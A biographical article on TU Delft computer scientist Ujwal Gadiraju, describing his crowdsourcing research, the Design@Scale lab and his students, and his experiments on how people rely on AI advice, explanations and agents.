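# Ujwal Gadiraju: from crowdsourcing research at L3S to human-AI interaction at TU Delft

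## Education, posts and the two fields of his research

Ujwal Gadiraju is a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) in the Netherlands, where he is an associate professor in the Web Information Systems group. He is known for research on microtask crowdsourcing, in which many people complete small paid tasks online, such as labelling an image or answering a survey. He also studies human-AI decision-making, including how people use advice from AI systems and whether they can tell when to follow it. He began his crowdsourcing research in Hannover, where he received his doctorate in 2017. He has been based in Delft since 2020, and his main subject there has become people's reliance on AI.

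### Career

Gadiraju earned a bachelor's degree in computer science and engineering at VIT University in India in 2010 and a master's in computer science at TU Delft in 2012, according to 4TU.Centre for Engineering Education's *Ujwal Gadiraju*, a biography on the site of the four Dutch technical universities. As a student he worked with Web Information Systems, the group that later hired him. He and four members of the group wrote *Groundhog Day* (Tao, Abel and colleagues, 2013), a paper on detecting near-duplicate messages on Twitter.

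For his doctorate he moved to the L3S Research Center, a computer science institute in Hannover with close ties to the city's Leibniz University. He probably started in 2013. In the acknowledgements of his 2017 thesis, *It's Getting Crowded! Improving the Effectiveness of Microtask Crowdsourcing*, which he signed that July, he looks back on "the last four years". The earliest paper he counts as a product of his doctorate is a 2013 workshop paper.

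His supervisor was Wolfgang Nejdl, whom Academia Europaea's undated curriculum vitae, *Wolfgang Nejdl*, describes as a full professor in Hannover since 1995 and head of L3S. The L3S Research Center's news about publication awards for late 2025 names Bodo Rosenhahn as director. The centre's web pages, including Nekrasova's *Introducing Apoorva Upadhyaya*, now carry the subtitle "Trustworthy AI & Digital Transformation". When Gadiraju was there, much of the work around him treated the web as data. His own early papers deal with extracting events from Wikipedia, crawling linked datasets, and mining the web for architectural patterns as part of a wider effort to preserve building archives. Crowdsourcing was not a common subject at L3S, but Gadiraju credits Nejdl and Stefan Dietze, a frequent co-author, with giving him the freedom to pursue it. He did his first work on microtasks with a fellow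 researcher, Ricardo Kawase.

Gadiraju defended his thesis on 24 October 2017. Nejdl was the first examiner, and the other two were Michael Rohs and Gianluca Demartini, who had co-written four of the papers on which the thesis draws. Gadiraju received the degree summa cum laude, according to a biography at LTRC, a language technology centre in Hyderabad. The computer science bibliography dblp lists a German summary of the thesis in a volume of outstanding dissertations from 2017. He stayed at L3S as a postdoctoral researcher until 2020 and then joined Web Information Systems in Delft.

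His biographies give different ranks at Delft because they date from different years. Weizenbaum Institute's *Prof. Ujwal Gadiraju*, a profile connected with a fellowship in early 2022, calls him an assistant professor. LTRC's biography calls him a tenured assistant professor and must date from spring 2022 or later, since it mentions an award nomination at that year's Web Conference. The biography at the 4TU.Centre for Engineering Education gives the same rank but is probably later, since it counts more than 200 peer-reviewed articles and LTRC's counts 125. His group's page, TU Delft's *Ujwal Gadiraju*, gives a higher rank in a copy from February 2026. None of these pages dates the promotion. It came between spring 2022 and February 2026, but probably not in the first year or so, because his article count grew so much while he was still an assistant professor.

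Gadiraju has also received ten paper awards at leading conferences, according to his 4TU biography. One, at the ACM Hypertext conference in 2017, was for a thesis study of how clearly requesters describe their tasks. He received three at HCOMP, the main conference on human computation and crowdsourcing, one each year from 2020 to 2022; the first was for best student paper. The most recent award listed on TU Delft's *U.K. (Ujwal) Gadiraju* page is from AIES 2023, a conference on AI, ethics and society, for a paper about the toolkits developers use to check AI systems for unfairness.

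At the university, he co-leads his group's research line on crowd computing and human-centred AI, helps manage the TU Delft AI Labs and is a director of one of them, Design@Scale. The table lists his roles elsewhere, as given on the group page in February 2026 unless otherwise noted.

| Role | What it involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Vice-Chair, CHI Netherlands | Association of Dutch academics and practitioners in human-computer interaction | Current |
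| Distinguished Reviewer, *ACM Transactions on Interactive Intelligent Systems* | Seat on the journal's editorial board | Current |
| Co-Editor, two Frontiers in AI journals | Human-centred AI and crowd computing; user modelling and recommendations | Both past and current on the same page |
| Distinguished Speaker, ACM | Lecturer for the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing | Past |
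| Research Fellow, Weizenbaum Institute | Member of a research group on the criticality of AI-based systems | Past (January to March 2022) |
| Advisory board, Deeploy | Adviser to a company whose field is MLOps, the running and monitoring of machine-learning models in use | Past |
| Associate Editor, *Behaviour & Information Technology* | Editing for a Taylor and Francis journal | Past |
| Co-Editor-in-Chief, *Human Computation* | Editing for a journal on the use of human effort in computing | In older biographies only, such as TU Delft's *Ujwal Gadiraju* on its online-learning site |

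### Microtask crowdsourcing

The journalist Jeff Howe coined the word crowdsourcing in 2005 for offering a job, through an open call, to anyone on the internet who can do it. Gadiraju begins his history of the idea with the statistician Francis Galton, who in 1907 analysed 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a county fair and found that their average was almost exactly right.

People answer such calls for different reasons. In 2011, players of Foldit, an online puzzle game about the shapes of proteins, took ten days to work out the structure of an enzyme from a monkey virus, a problem that had been open for almost 15 years. Three years later, about 8 million volunteers searched satellite images for the missing Malaysia Airlines flight MH370 but did not find it. Gadiraju's thesis deals with people who work for money rather than for play or altruism. A *requester*, who can be a person or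 an organisation, posts tasks on a platform and pays *crowd workers* to complete them. The two platforms in the thesis are Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened to the public in November 2005, and CrowdFlower, which was founded in 2007 and drew its workers from partner sites.

Suppose a requester has 10,000 street photographs and wants to know which of them show a bicycle, perhaps to train a machine-learning system. She divides the job into 1,000 microtasks of ten photographs each, writes a few lines of instructions, offers a few cents for each microtask and posts them all. She may also restrict who can take part. This is called pre-selection, and requesters typically do it with a qualification test or a trial on a small sample of the real work.

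A crowd worker picks a task that involves labelling ten photographs by ticking boxes. The requester has already labelled one of them herself, as a gold-standard question. The worker cannot tell it from the others, so a wrong answer to it casts doubt on the other nine. In one survey for the thesis, 433 of 1,000 workers failed at least one check of this kind. The requester will usually also send each photograph to several workers, say five, and keep the label that most of them chose. If she accepts the work, the platform pays the worker. If she rejects it, the worker goes unpaid for the time spent and loses some reputation, which can make later tasks harder to get.

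A requester learns from a failed check that a label is wrong, but not why. The worker may have clicked at random to finish sooner, tried hard but been poor at the task without knowing it, read instructions that didn't say whether a bicycle sign counts as a bicycle, or struggled to see the photograph on a cheap phone. Rejection makes sense in the first case but is hard on the worker in the others. Gadiraju objected that requesters and platforms usually looked only at final results, "without paying heed to how the results were produced". The causes he studied in his thesis include unclear instructions and workers' misjudgement of their own ability.

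Researchers can also be requesters, using a platform to reach participants from many countries at any hour and run experiments at a scale few laboratories could manage. According to his Delft biographies, Gadiraju's crowdsourcing work includes large experiments on how humans and machines interact.

### Human-AI decision-making

In human-AI decision-making, a person makes the final decision with advice from an AI system. Suppose someone asks a bank for a €15,000 loan. A loan officer reads the file, notices an irregular income and is inclined to refuse. An AI system trained on earlier loans then predicts that the applicant will repay. The officer has to choose between her first judgement and the advice without yet knowing which is right.

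*Trust* is her attitude towards the system. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire, for instance by asking how far she agrees that the system is dependable. *Reliance* is what she does with the advice, and researchers measure it by whether she follows it. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a questionnaire about trust can wrongly predict what an officer will do. An officer who distrusts the system may still follow its advice to grant a loan because her manager demands a written justification whenever she overrules it. A colleague who trusts the system may reject the same advice because she has heard that the applicant's employer closed last week, which the system has no record of. Gadiraju's talk *Effective Human-AI Decision-Making or Everyone*, which Microsoft hosts online, covers the role of trust and ways to foster appropriate reliance as separate topics.

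*Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when it is right and keeping one's own judgement when it is wrong. The officer can fail at this in two ways. *Over-reliance* is following wrong advice, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right advice. With advice to grant the loan, the possibilities are these:

| | The applicant would repay (advice right) | The applicant would default (advice wrong) |
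|---|---|---|
| **Officer grants the loan** | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| **Officer refuses the loan** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

Persuading people to rely more on a system is therefore not the same as helping them decide well. In an invented example, the system is right on 80 of 100 applications and the officer, working alone, on 70. Both are right on 58 and both are wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 34, of which the system gets 22 right and the officer 12.

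If she always follows the system, she makes 80 correct decisions, and if she never does, she makes 70. If she sided with the right party in every disagreement, she would make 92. The advice can therefore improve her decisions only in the 34 files where she and the system disagree, but nothing in a file shows whether it is one of the 22 the system gets right or one of the 12 she gets right. The advice can't help with the 8 errors they share, because it agrees with what she already thinks and gives her no reason to look again. By the definition above, these errors count as over-reliance, although the system has not changed her mind.

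These decisions are also hard to score in practice, because a bank learns whether a loan was sound only when the borrower has repaid it or defaulted, and it never learns what a refused applicant would have done. Researchers can avoid this problem by using old cases whose outcomes they know but hide from the participants. They can then sort each decision into the right cell of the table.

How the officer handles a disagreement depends partly on how good she thinks she is. People who are weak at a task tend to overestimate how well they do it, which is called the *Dunning–Kruger effect*. David Dunning and Justin Kruger's explanation was that the knowledge people lack for doing the task is often the same knowledge they would need to notice their mistakes. To look for the effect, researchers give people a test, ask them to estimate their results, sort them into quarters by their true scores and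 compare estimates with scores in each quarter. The bottom quarter typically guesses much too high. Some of that gap may be a statistical artefact, since people with very low scores have probably had some bad luck and have little room to guess lower.

In his thesis, Gadiraju applied the idea to crowd workers and proposed that requesters select them both by their scores and by how accurately they judge their own performance. Misjudging one's own performance can also do damage at the bank. An officer who believes she gets 90 files in 100 right, when she gets 70, will see no reason to defer to a system that gets 80. She will overrule it in most of the 34 disagreements, although the system is right in 22 of the 34.

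## The Delft lab, collaborators and doctoral students

When Gadiraju returned to Delft in 2020, the university had begun to set up 24 AI labs, where specialists in the foundations of AI work with researchers who have a practical use for it. It launched eight of them in February 2021, including the Design@Scale lab (D@S Lab). Gerd Kortuem, a professor in the Faculty of Industrial Design Engineering, established the lab with Evangelos Niforatos from the same faculty and two computer scientists, Jie Yang and Gadiraju, according to TU Delft's launch announcement (*D@S Lab*).

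### The Design@Scale lab

The founders thought that design projects were too small for the problems designers now face, such as public health, mobility and climate action. A few designers usually work with a few users for a short time. The pandemic had made these limits obvious, because designers struggled to reach large numbers of people remotely and had no good way to follow the effects of their work over several years.

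Their remedy was *hybrid intelligence*, which combines human and artificial intelligence to work on the same problem, and they wanted the lab to become a centre of excellence in "Hybrid Intelligence for Societal-Scale Design". According to the announcement, hybrid intelligence could be used at every stage of a project, from organising large groups of people to predicting what a design would do and adapting it afterwards.

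A later project description, TU Delft's *Design at Scale (D@S) Lab*, is more practical. Designers who want to understand a group of people collect long interviews, many photographs and days of video. Analysing this material takes so much work that they study only a few people. If software that processes language and images did part of the collecting and sorting, designers could study many more people and use their own time for work that needs intuition, such as designing a prototype.

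In March 2021 the lab advertised four doctoral posts, two of them in the design faculty (TU Delft, *Four new PhD positions in Design@Scale Lab*, 2021). One of these two was about video diaries recorded on phones or wearable cameras, and how users, experts and designers could annotate them together with AI. It almost certainly went to Tianhao He, since TU Delft's *T. (Tianhao) He* lists video-based design as his subject and the lab as his affiliation. In 2024 he and his colleagues published MarkupLens, a tool that helps designers analyse video, and DesignMinds, which uses language models to help them find ideas in it.

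The other design post was about chatbots as partners in user research. Denis Bulygin probably took it, as a doctoral student of Niforatos and Kortuem. Three months into the project, Bulygin (2022) wrote a plan, *How do Conversational Agents Transform Qualitative Interviews*, that sets out what researchers might gain by letting a chatbot conduct interviews. It can talk to many people at once in any time zone, it keeps to the script, and people sometimes tell it things they would not tell a person. In one study Bulygin cites, a hiring manager using a chatbot got through 290 job applicants in two hours, while someone without it took two weeks to get through 400.

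But researchers who read the transcripts without having conducted the interviews may have missed the facial expressions, and they have few agreed measures of the quality of the answers. Bulygin planned to develop such measures first and then use them to compare spoken answers with typed ones.

Applicants for the two computer science posts were to contact Gadiraju or Yang. "Human-AI Interaction for Design at Scale" was the closest to Gadiraju's work. The student would study how closely a system's behaviour matches people's own understanding of a task, and how best to explain that behaviour to them and support their decisions. To do this, the student would engage large groups of people through conversational interfaces, a method that drew on Gadiraju's experience with crowd work.

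Garrett Allen seems to have taken this post. Allen's *CV* lists a doctorate in human-centric AI at TU Delft from 2021, and a copy of a Stack Overflow profile called *gallen*, apparently Allen's, names the lab. The papers that followed have little to do with design. Allen and Gadiraju wrote about having crowd workers enter answers by gesture, with the workers' health in mind. They also wrote with Yang and the Delft researcher Maria Soledad Pera about conversational AI that could help children search the web in class. Mike Beijen, who had done a master's project with Gadiraju on web search under time pressure, co-wrote another paper on that subject.

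The last post, on human-in-the-loop AI, was about finding out what the people involved in a design need from an AI system, testing the system against those needs and using human input to improve it. Lorenzo Corti's work fits this description. He builds tools that let practitioners diagnose their own models, and in 2024 he, Yang and others published a study of how the explanations lung specialists need from AI change over time. Corti names Yang and Geert-Jan Houben as his supervisors in *Lorenzo Corti*, and Yang's *PhD Students* lists 2022 as his starting year.

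None of the four posts was about predicting or monitoring a design's effects on society, which had been a large part of the announcement. The posts mostly produced tools for designers and studies of how people use AI. The lab shows a similar shift in its project list, TU Delft's *Projects*. It classes only one of the five projects, on chatbots in design, as applied AI and the other four as fundamental. One of those four seeks ways to judge a machine-learning model by its value to the people concerned as well as by its accuracy.

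Two of the other projects relate to Gadiraju's interest in reliance. In ANIE, researchers use analogies to make AI systems easier to understand. The project description starts from the loan officer's difficulty in a disagreement with the system and includes the question of whether people should "rely on AI only when in doubt". The second project is about groups, because most of what researchers know about trust and reliance comes from one person using one system, and they know little about how it applies to several people using several systems together.

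The lab still existed in February 2026, when TU Delft described Gadiraju as one of the lab's directors. *Design at Scale Lab*, an undated page on the site of Mondai, the university's AI centre, also lists it, using text from the lab's own page. It is less clear how much the members still do together. The pages of Tianhao He, Allen and Corti still describe all three as doctoral candidates, but those pages are undated.

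### The Kappa research line

Gadiraju co-leads Kappa, his group's crowd-computing research line, with Yang. Its starting point is that machine-learning models need a great many good examples, in the right proportions, to learn a pattern well. TU Delft's *crowd computing* points out that collecting these is slow, expensive and sometimes impossible. The researchers propose asking crowds for knowledge "at the conceptual level" instead of buying more labels, which would be a requester's usual response.

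ARCH, one of the Design@Scale projects, is an attempt to find gaps in what a model has learned methodically. People examine how the model behaves and work out what it should have learned. For example, the requester's system, trained on street photographs, might find most bicycles but miss one lying on a beach. Nearly all the bicycles in its training data stood upright beside a road, so it learned to rely on the road. Another thousand labelled street scenes would not help much, but a person who examines which features the system uses can say that a bicycle has two wheels and a frame and that the road doesn't matter.

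Kappa's second subject is human-AI interaction, including how people make sense of AI systems. The group presents this work on a page shared with another line, Epsilon, and the projects listed there include several chatbots. One, Dandelion, asks students how they are doing, which teachers found hard to judge while most teaching was online. Another, Trainbot, teaches motivational interviewing, a counselling method, to people without training in the field. Gadiraju's 4TU biography also mentions partners in healthcare and finance.

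The lab and the research line overlap a good deal. Gadiraju and Yang help run both, and Corti belongs to both. The main difference is that the lab brings in the design faculty, while Kappa is part of computer science.

### Doctoral students

A Dutch doctorate has a *promotor*, the professor formally responsible for it, and often a *copromotor*, a second formal supervisor who is frequently a less senior researcher working closely with the student. At Delft the copromotor sits on the doctoral committee with independent members from other groups and universities. The title page of Sara Salimzadeh's thesis lists the promotor and copromotor together under the statement that the promotors have approved the thesis.

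Gadiraju has been copromotor of at least three Delft doctorates. The first is in his older field, crowdsourcing. In *Conversational Crowdsourcing*, Qiu (2021) gave crowd workers their tasks in a chat window instead of the usual web form. Qiu's acknowledgements mention "fun discussions and online gatherings" with Gadiraju for each of their joint publications, so Gadiraju clearly took an active part in the work. Qiu had spent four years on the doctorate by then, so he must have started well before Gadiraju moved to Delft.

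The later two are about decisions with AI. *Living in the Age of AI* (Salimzadeh, 2024) examines how the setting of a decision, such as the complexity of the task or the presence of a second person, affects what people do with AI advice. AI for Fintech Research, a collaboration between the bank ING and TU Delft, supported the work. *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (He, 2025) examines how explanations, control over the process and people's views of their own ability affect whether they rely on AI appropriately.

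| Student | Thesis | Defence | Promotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sihang Qiu | *Conversational Crowdsourcing* | 4 October 2021 | Geert-Jan Houben and Alessandro Bozzon |
| Sara Salimzadeh | *Living in the Age of AI* | 3 December 2024 | Arie van Deursen |
| Gaole He | *Towards Effective Human-AI Collaboration* | 23 October 2025 | Geert-Jan Houben |

Shreyan Biswas is a current doctoral student who, according to the profile page *Shreyan Biswas*, studies generative AI in human-computer interaction under Gadiraju. TU Delft's *Design at Scale Lab* lists an earlier master's project by Biswas, supervised by Yang and Stefan Buijsman, on what philosophy can contribute to interpreting machine-learning models. Biswas co-founded a start-up before returning for the doctorate.

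Gadiraju has also written papers with doctoral students who had other formal supervisors, including Tim Draws of Web Information Systems, Mireia Yurrita Semperena and Alisa Rieger. Yurrita Semperena's promotors were Bozzon and Sylvia Pont, and Rieger had Houben as promotor and Pera as copromotor.

### Collaborations by subject

Gadiraju's work with Yurrita Semperena and Bozzon focuses on the person a decision is about rather than the person who uses the AI advice. In the loan example, this is the applicant, who never sees the system. Yurrita Semperena (2025) calls such people decision subjects in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*. A system is contestable if people can intervene in it throughout its life, which for decision subjects means above all being able to influence the outcome.

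In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita Semperena, Verma and colleagues, including Gadiraju and Bozzon, studied what people would need to contest algorithmic decisions about them. They used the case of an algorithm that helps a public authority detect illegal holiday rentals, and interviewed 21 people who had rented out their own homes and whose knowledge of AI varied. The interviewees wanted help making sense of a decision together with others, support when contesting it, and a proper account of who is responsible.

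An explanation on a screen would meet only part of the first request. The researchers conclude that contesting a decision is cooperative work. They want future research to study collective as well as individual action, and to open more stages of an AI system's development to challenge. Their evidence is about what people say they need in one scenario, and an authority could meet all of those needs and still uphold a wrong decision.

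A related study in *U.K. Gadiraju*, TU Delft's list of his publications, is about whether people find a decision fairer when humans and algorithms make it together. Many safeguards are based on the idea that human intervention protects the people concerned. That protection may fail if the loan officer over-relies on the system, because her presence then does not help an applicant it has wrongly rejected.

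Gadiraju and Agathe Balayn have studied the people who build AI systems, including in the prize-winning 2023 paper on fairness toolkits. These toolkits can show, for instance, whether a loan model refuses one group of applicants more often than another. Balayn was a postdoctoral researcher with Yang in 2023 and now works at Microsoft Research.

A more recent paper is about trust in the supply chain of large language models. One company may train a model, a second adapt it for hospitals and a third sell it as part of a records system. A doctor who relies on the result relies on all three companies, and the later companies rely on the earlier ones. The paper argues that research on trust in AI covers only a few of these relationships, mainly the one between end user and system, and is rarely done outside the laboratory. This is a fair criticism of much of the field, including the kind of experiments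 Gadiraju runs, in which participants usually use a single system and know nothing about its makers.

Gadiraju, Rieger and Pera all study web search on debated topics. A search engine's ranking affects what people read before they make up their minds. In *Striving for Responsible Opinion Formation in Web Search on Debated Topics*, Rieger (2024) writes that people find it tiring to engage with opposing views and are prone to bias when a subject stirs their emotions. Rieger also writes that search engines rank pages by criteria outsiders can't inspect, may show too narrow a range of views and may encourage over-reliance.

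After several user studies, Rieger concluded that the most serious problems come from the interaction between searcher and system, and that simple fixes could make matters worse. The thesis therefore examines both measures that steer people's searches and measures that strengthen their own judgement, with the aim of leaving them free to search as they like. Gadiraju has since studied how search results and AI-generated podcasts together influence attitudes on controversial topics.

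Gadiraju's co-authors on *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust* (Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the CHI conference on human-computer interaction, include researchers from Melbourne, Singapore, Aalborg, Notre Dame, Tokyo and Oulu. Simo Hosio, the co-author from Oulu, had been an independent member of Qiu's doctoral committee five years earlier.

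## Experiments and public statements on relying on AI advice

To find out whether people rely on AI advice appropriately, an experimenter has to know what they would have done without it. Gadiraju and his co-authors therefore usually ask participants to decide alone first, then show them the system's advice and ask them to decide again. If a participant's first answer matches the advice, the experimenter can't tell from the second whether the participant followed the system or kept to their own view. The useful cases are those in which the first answer differs from the advice and one of them is right.

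### Two measures of reliance

*Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which a person who was wrong switches to correct advice. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which a person who was right resists wrong advice. Both run from 0 to 1.

Suppose the loan officer disagrees with the system about 15 files. In 10 of them she is wrong and the system is right, and she switches in 6, so her relative AI reliance is 0.6. In the other 5 she is right, and she keeps her answer in 2, so her relative self-reliance is 0.4. She over-relied on the system in the 3 files where she gave up a correct decision, and she rejected good advice in 4 others.

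Neither figure means much alone, because an officer can score 1 on the first by always switching, or 1 on the second by never switching, without judging the advice at all. In both cases the other score is 0. The officer in the example switches in 60% of the files where the system is right and in 60% of those where it is wrong, so she would do as well by switching at random.

### Training people to judge themselves and the system

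The experiments of 2023 and 2024 were mainly about people who rely too little. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, asked whether the Dunning–Kruger effect, which Gadiraju had already studied in crowd workers, leads people to reject good advice. They gave 249 people on the crowdsourcing platform Prolific a series of logic questions with four possible answers. In one, a physician argues that people in their country must get fewer ulcers than people in two similar countries, because doctors there prescribe less ulcer medicine. Participants had to pick the fact that would most strengthen the argument. (It is that someone with an ulcer is as likely to get a prescription there as in the other two.)

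Each participant answered two sets of six questions with advice from an AI system that was right on four questions in each set, and estimated their own score after each set. On the first set, 101 people overestimated their score, including 46 of the 63 people in the lowest-scoring group and 7 of the 63 in the highest. The overestimators had an average relative AI reliance of 0.27 and got 45% of the questions right, compared with 0.58 and 61% for people who judged their score correctly.

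Some of this gap comes from how the researchers formed the groups. They classed people as overestimators by subtracting the true score from the estimate, so anyone who did badly, including by rejecting good advice, was more likely to end up in that group.

Between the two sets, half the participants received a tutorial with four questions, the correct answers and, for anyone who had answered wrongly, an explanation of the mistake. Among the 87 people in the tutorial groups who had misjudged their first score, the average error in estimating their score fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but their trust in the system hardly changed.

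The effect on reliance was mixed. People who had overestimated themselves improved on both measures, from 0.24 to 0.36 for AI reliance and from 0.29 to 0.52 for self-reliance, but neither gain met the study's corrected threshold for statistical significance. Those who had underestimated themselves got much worse, with accuracy falling from 73% to 55% and self-reliance from 0.72 to 0.30.

Gadiraju and his colleagues suggest that the underestimators saw the system make mistakes in the tutorial and concluded that they were better than it. Chance probably also played a part, since people who do unusually well on one set of six questions tend to do less well on the next. When they compared all the groups on the second set, the tutorial made no significant difference. They overstate these results in the abstract, where they call the tutorial highly effective at promoting appropriate reliance among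 overestimators.

A year later, in *To Err Is AI!* (2024), He, Bharos and Gadiraju tried to teach people about the system's weaknesses instead of their own. The 234 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, in two sets of ten, with help from a system that was right on eight in each set. The system highlighted the ten words that most influenced its prediction.

Between the sets, three groups "debugged" the system on eight further reviews. They corrected highlights that made no sense, said whether the advice was right and then received feedback. One group saw the system's successes first, another saw its failures first and a third saw the reviews in random order. A control group judged the same eight reviews without feedback.

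Debugging made participants more dismissive of the system, although the researchers had expected it to make them more discerning. Across the three groups, average accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, relative AI reliance from 0.38 to 0.30 and self-reliance from 0.64 to 0.61, but only the fall in accuracy was significant. The group that saw the failures first had the clearest drop in AI reliance, from 0.43 to 0.29. Participants thought the system was right on about six reviews in ten, when it was right on eight.

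The training examples may be partly to blame. In both studies the system was right on only half of the training questions, but on 67% of the real ones in the first study and 80% in the second. Anyone who took the training as a fair sample would have learned to trust the system too little.

### Why explanations can raise over-reliance

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people each judged ten loan applications, with advice from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Participants saw eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history, and decided whether the person was creditworthy. They then saw the system's advice and decided again.

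The control group received the advice alone. The other groups could also explore five kinds of explanation, including which facts had counted most, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, and what the system would predict for a slightly different applicant. One group used a dashboard and another a chatbot with fixed options. A third used a chatbot that steered them back to the three facts they had called most important. In a follow-up to the preregistered study, the researchers added a final group that could type questions freely to an assistant built on GPT-4.

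| Group | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 62% |
| Dashboard | 0.50 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Chatbot with fixed options | 0.60 | 0.23 | 67% |
| Chatbot that steered users to their own criteria | 0.52 | 0.26 | 64% |
| GPT-4 assistant | 0.48 | 0.11 | 63% |

People with explanations accepted more good advice and far more bad advice. The loss of self-reliance was significant in all four groups. Only the chatbot with fixed options significantly increased AI reliance over the control group, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. Accuracy did not differ significantly, although people with the GPT-4 assistant spent an average of 62 minutes on the study, compared with 22 minutes for the control group.

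An explanation of this kind describes how the system reached its prediction, and the system can produce one for a wrong prediction as easily as for a right one. The loan officer may learn that the applicant's income and clean credit history counted most, which is true of the system whether or not the applicant later defaults. She now has sensible reasons as well as a prediction, and she may feel that she has checked it. But the explanation cannot include anything missing from the system's data, such as a recent job loss.

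He and colleagues suggest that the cause is an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand how something works better than they do. The GPT-4 results fit this idea, since that group received the most fluent explanations and had the lowest self-reliance. The facts its members named as important also matched the system's ranking less closely than those named by the other groups given explanations. Participants who said they understood the system well tended to over-rely on it.

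However, the experiment did not test the illusion directly. People who are inclined to trust technology may simply give high ratings for understanding and also follow more advice. According to the abstract, chatbot users had a better understanding than dashboard users, but the researchers found no significant difference in their own test.

Explanations don't always have this effect. In the 2023 experiment, half of the participants saw the most important passages of each logic question highlighted, which made no significant difference to their reliance on the AI advice. Most found the highlights only slightly helpful. In the 2025 thesis that brings these studies together, Gaole He reports that explanations by analogy may also produce an illusion of understanding and so lead to over-reliance.

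### Agents that plan and act

Advice on a loan is a single prediction, but an AI agent can carry out a whole task, so a person has to follow several steps to catch its mistakes. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people use an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

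This study measured trust rather than the two reliance shares. Participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result, and the researchers checked whether that trust was justified. On the three errands with flawed plans, only 3% to 27% of participants judged the plan correctly, depending on the errand and the group. Being able to edit the plan made no significant difference on these errands. The flawed plans were clear and well organised, which probably made them convincing.

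People who could edit the agent's plans sometimes damaged good ones. The original plan for the alarm errand was correct, and the agent completed the errand correctly in 89% to 95% of cases without editing, compared with 75% to 82% with editing. Editing helped a little with the currency errand, where the plan had combined two transactions into one step and the agent carried out only one of them. The success rate for that errand was 0% without editing and 10% to 13% with it.

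Supervising the actions worked better on the trip to Japan. The plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Success rates were 3% to 6% without supervision and 22% to 23% with it, so most people still missed the error. Across all six errands, the four groups did not differ significantly in how often they got the right result, and both kinds of involvement made the work more demanding. The researchers suggest letting the agent do a trial run first, so that a person can inspect the plan and its results together before deciding where to step in.

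### Limits of the evidence

All four experiments recruited people online, paid them a few pence extra for each correct result and lasted about an hour or less. A loan officer has training, sees thousands of files, learns over time where a system tends to fail and has a job to lose. These differences could make her more careful than the participants, or more inclined to follow the system to save time. This limitation is common in the field. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found that 20 had used novices. Attempts to improve reliance helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six.

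The type of task may matter too. In a 2024 thesis, Salimzadeh used trip planning to compare diagnostic tasks, in which people work out what is true now, with prognostic tasks, in which they predict what will happen. Prognosis adds uncertainty that neither the person nor the system can remove. Lending is prognostic, whereas a careful reader can find the answers to the logic questions.

The systems are also old by the standards of late 2026. Even with a perfect plan, the GPT-3.5 agent got about a third of the errands wrong, so its success rates are weak evidence about current agents. The findings about people may last longer, because in the 2023 and 2024 studies the researchers set the system's accuracy themselves and tested how people handle advice that is right most of the time. A better system makes fewer errors, but each one may be harder to spot if the system is also more convincing.

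Self-reliance is hard to measure in these studies because a person can show it only when the system is wrong, which happened twice in each set of questions in the 2023 and 2024 studies and three times in the loan study. Many participants must have answered correctly at first in only one of those cases, or in none, so the averages depend heavily on how researchers count people with no relevant case. This especially affects the 2023 comparison, because weak participants have fewer correct answers to defend. The loan study is less vulnerable because participants were randomly assigned a kind of explanation.

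The two measures also leave out every case in which the person and the system make the same mistake, and they may not reward the right behaviour. If the officer knows only that the system is right more often than she is, her best policy is to follow it every time. In the loan experiment, that would have produced 70% correct decisions, more than any group achieved, but a relative self-reliance of 0. Raees and Papangelis consider this mere compliance, because the person has not distinguished good advice from bad, but a bank that cares mainly about its losses might reasonably prefer it.

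### Human oversight and Gadiraju's stated views

People's ability to tell good advice from bad has also become a legal question. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), these people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to defer to it, override its output and stop it. The EU has postponed the duties for one large class of high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III, from August 2026 to December 2027.

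*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which Gadiraju co-wrote with 19 others, presents a framework for human oversight of AI. The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. The paper defines oversight as deliberate human activity meant to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. Under this definition, someone must monitor the system and be able to intervene, and oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely or less severe.

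They describe three levels of ambition. At the lowest, a person takes over when the system fails. At the next, the person detects its errors and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person and the system together perform better than either alone, which requires appropriate reliance.

The framework also divides oversight among several people. When a hospital uses AI to detect bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct a single result, a senior colleague can audit decisions and a safety officer can watch for a gradual decline in the system's performance. The loan experiment is a good argument for this arrangement, because participants were free to reject any advice, yet those given explanations usually gave up correct answers when the system was wrong. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving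 them the means to do it.

This joint position concerns risks such as malfunction, attacks on AI systems and unfair treatment, especially in high-risk uses such as healthcare. It is partly a response to regulation, but it is mainly about how to make the oversight that regulation requires work in practice.

In talks, Gadiraju has called effective human-AI decision-making a "Sisyphean task". The goal in his recent joint papers is the highest of the three levels, in which people and AI systems do better together than either does alone. Participants in the logic, hotel-review and loan experiments fell short of this goal, doing on average about 10, 16 and 6 percentage points worse, respectively, than the system would have done alone.

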